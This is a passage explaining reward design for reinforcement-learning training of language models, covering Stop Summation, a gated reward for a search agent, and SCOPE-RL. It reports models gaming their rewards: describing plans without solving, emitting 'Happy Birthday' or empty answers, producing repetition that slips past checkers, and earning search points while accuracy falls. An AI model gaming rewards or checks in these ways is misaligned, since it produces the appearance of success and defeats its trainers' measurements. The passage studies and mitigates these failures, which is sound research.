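Gao and colleagues also tested two simpler rules on artificially padded solutions. One subtracted a constant for each step, and the other divided the total by the number of steps. Both could still give a padded solution more reward than the original. A constant penalty has the same weakness here as it had for the vehicle. It would have to exceed 0.95 to deter vague steps that score 0.95, and then almost every useful step would lose reward too.

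### Judging a solution by its worst step

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) sets a solution's value to the lowest of its step scores instead of their sum, so additional good steps can't raise it. In practice, the method multiplies each score by a weight that is much larger for low scores and leaves the rest of the training code unchanged.

They compared the two rules on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using step scores without checking the final answers. With the sum, training collapsed at step 25. By step 80, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks had dropped from 39.5% before training to around 30%. With the minimum, the best version reached 49.3%, compared with 48.3% for a model rewarded only for correct answers, and learned in about 30% of the training steps.

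The collapse under the sum differed from the padding that Gao and colleagues saw. The model learned to describe how it would approach a problem without solving it, because introductory remarks received high scores, while actual calculations could be wrong and lose reward.

The minimum could also be exploited. By about step 270, the model had started to answer with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the process reward model, which reads from left to right and can't detect when a harmless opening won't lead to a solution. The minimum probably made it worse, because an additional step can lower a solution's value but never raise it. Stopping early avoids that loss, much as crashing lets a vehicle escape a penalty for distance.

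Cheng and colleagues saw this fault in every experiment that used only step scores. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems greatly reduced it and raised average accuracy to 53.3%.

Even checking answers doesn't always prevent repetition. In another run, with the step scores doubled, the model began producing long, repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. Training collapsed within five updates. Treating highly repetitive solutions as wrong didn't help much, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the repetition test missed.

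### Easy points and correct answers

Some rewards go wrong without any cycle, because the agent can earn easy points instead of doing the task. Verma's book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter language model that answers questions by searching a collection of documents. Its reward summed five terms. One measured, from 0 to 1, how well the words of its answer matched the correct answer. Another rewarded answers whose words appeared in the documents it had found. The other three penalised searching too much, repeating searches and writing malformed search commands.

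Between training steps 500 and 1,000, the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%, while the reward stayed near 0.50. Verma explains that the model could earn points for good search behaviour whether or not its answer was right. Verma describes the model as searching a lot, but the figures show about one search per question by step 1,000, so it may have been avoiding penalties instead. The size of the fall is also uncertain if it was measured in the small evaluations Verma used early in the project, which had about 36 questions per dataset.

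Training collapsed around step 1,302. Verma suspected that the limit on response length was the cause and doubled it, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The repair was to multiply the other four terms by a gate that depends on correctness. If f is the match with the correct answer and A is the weighted total of the other terms, the new reward is

f + f·σ(f)·A,

where σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). The gate f·σ(f) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 for a half match and 0.73 for a perfect one. A wrong answer therefore earns nothing for good search behaviour.

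This is the same idea as multiplying closeness by progress, and it has the same problem with negative values. When A is negative, the gate penalizes correct answers most. If the penalties add up to more than about 1.37, a perfect answer scores below zero and a completely wrong answer scores zero, so the weights have to be small enough to prevent this.

Verma reports that the gate stopped the model from gaining reward by getting worse. In a later comparison, a model trained without the gate still learned but did worse than the gated version. A model rewarded only for matching the correct answer collapsed by about step 600 and made far too many searches. So the additional terms helped, but adding them directly to the reward was a poor way to use them.

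A gate also works only if the model already gets some answers right. If nearly every answer is wrong, the gate blocks nearly all the other terms and the reward becomes sparse again. For such cases, Verma suggests first training the model on examples, giving partial credit or starting with easier questions.

*SCOPE-RL* handles this by training in two stages. The first breaks problems the model usually gets wrong into a chain of sub-questions and gives partial credit for a sub-answer only if that answer and all earlier ones are correct. The model can't collect credit by guessing later answers, and it can't earn more by adding steps because the chain has a fixed length.

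Average accuracy on four mathematics and science benchmarks was 65.9% after this stage, compared with 60.2% when each correct sub-answer earned credit independently. Training on the same sub-questions with a reward only for the final answer gave 57.6%. Most of the benefit therefore appears to have come from the reward, not the sub-questions.

In the second stage, a wrong final answer earns nothing. For a correct one, another language model sorts the steps into useful, mechanical, redundant, backtracking and mistaken. The reward is then

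(share of useful steps) × (penalty factors) × (length factor).

*SCOPE-RL* rejects a sum because a short solution could offset poor reasoning, and a pure product because a single bad category could reduce the whole reward to zero. Each penalty factor is therefore 1 minus a fraction of the share of bad steps. If every step were mistaken, the factor for mistakes would still be 0.6.

The model receives this reward once per solution, and padding lowers it. A correct solution with ten useful steps receives a reward of about 0.45. Adding ten redundant steps halves the share of useful steps, lowers the penalty factor to 0.9 and reduces the length factor, so the reward falls to about 0.18.

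After the second stage, accuracy was 66.4%, only slightly higher than before, but solutions were 16% shorter. Removing the length factor made solutions longer than before the second stage and lowered accuracy to 63.3%. Skipping the separate first stage and using both rewards from the start gave 61.0% accuracy. These results support the order of the stages and the need for each part of the formula, but *SCOPE-RL* doesn't compare the second-stage product with a sum of the same terms.
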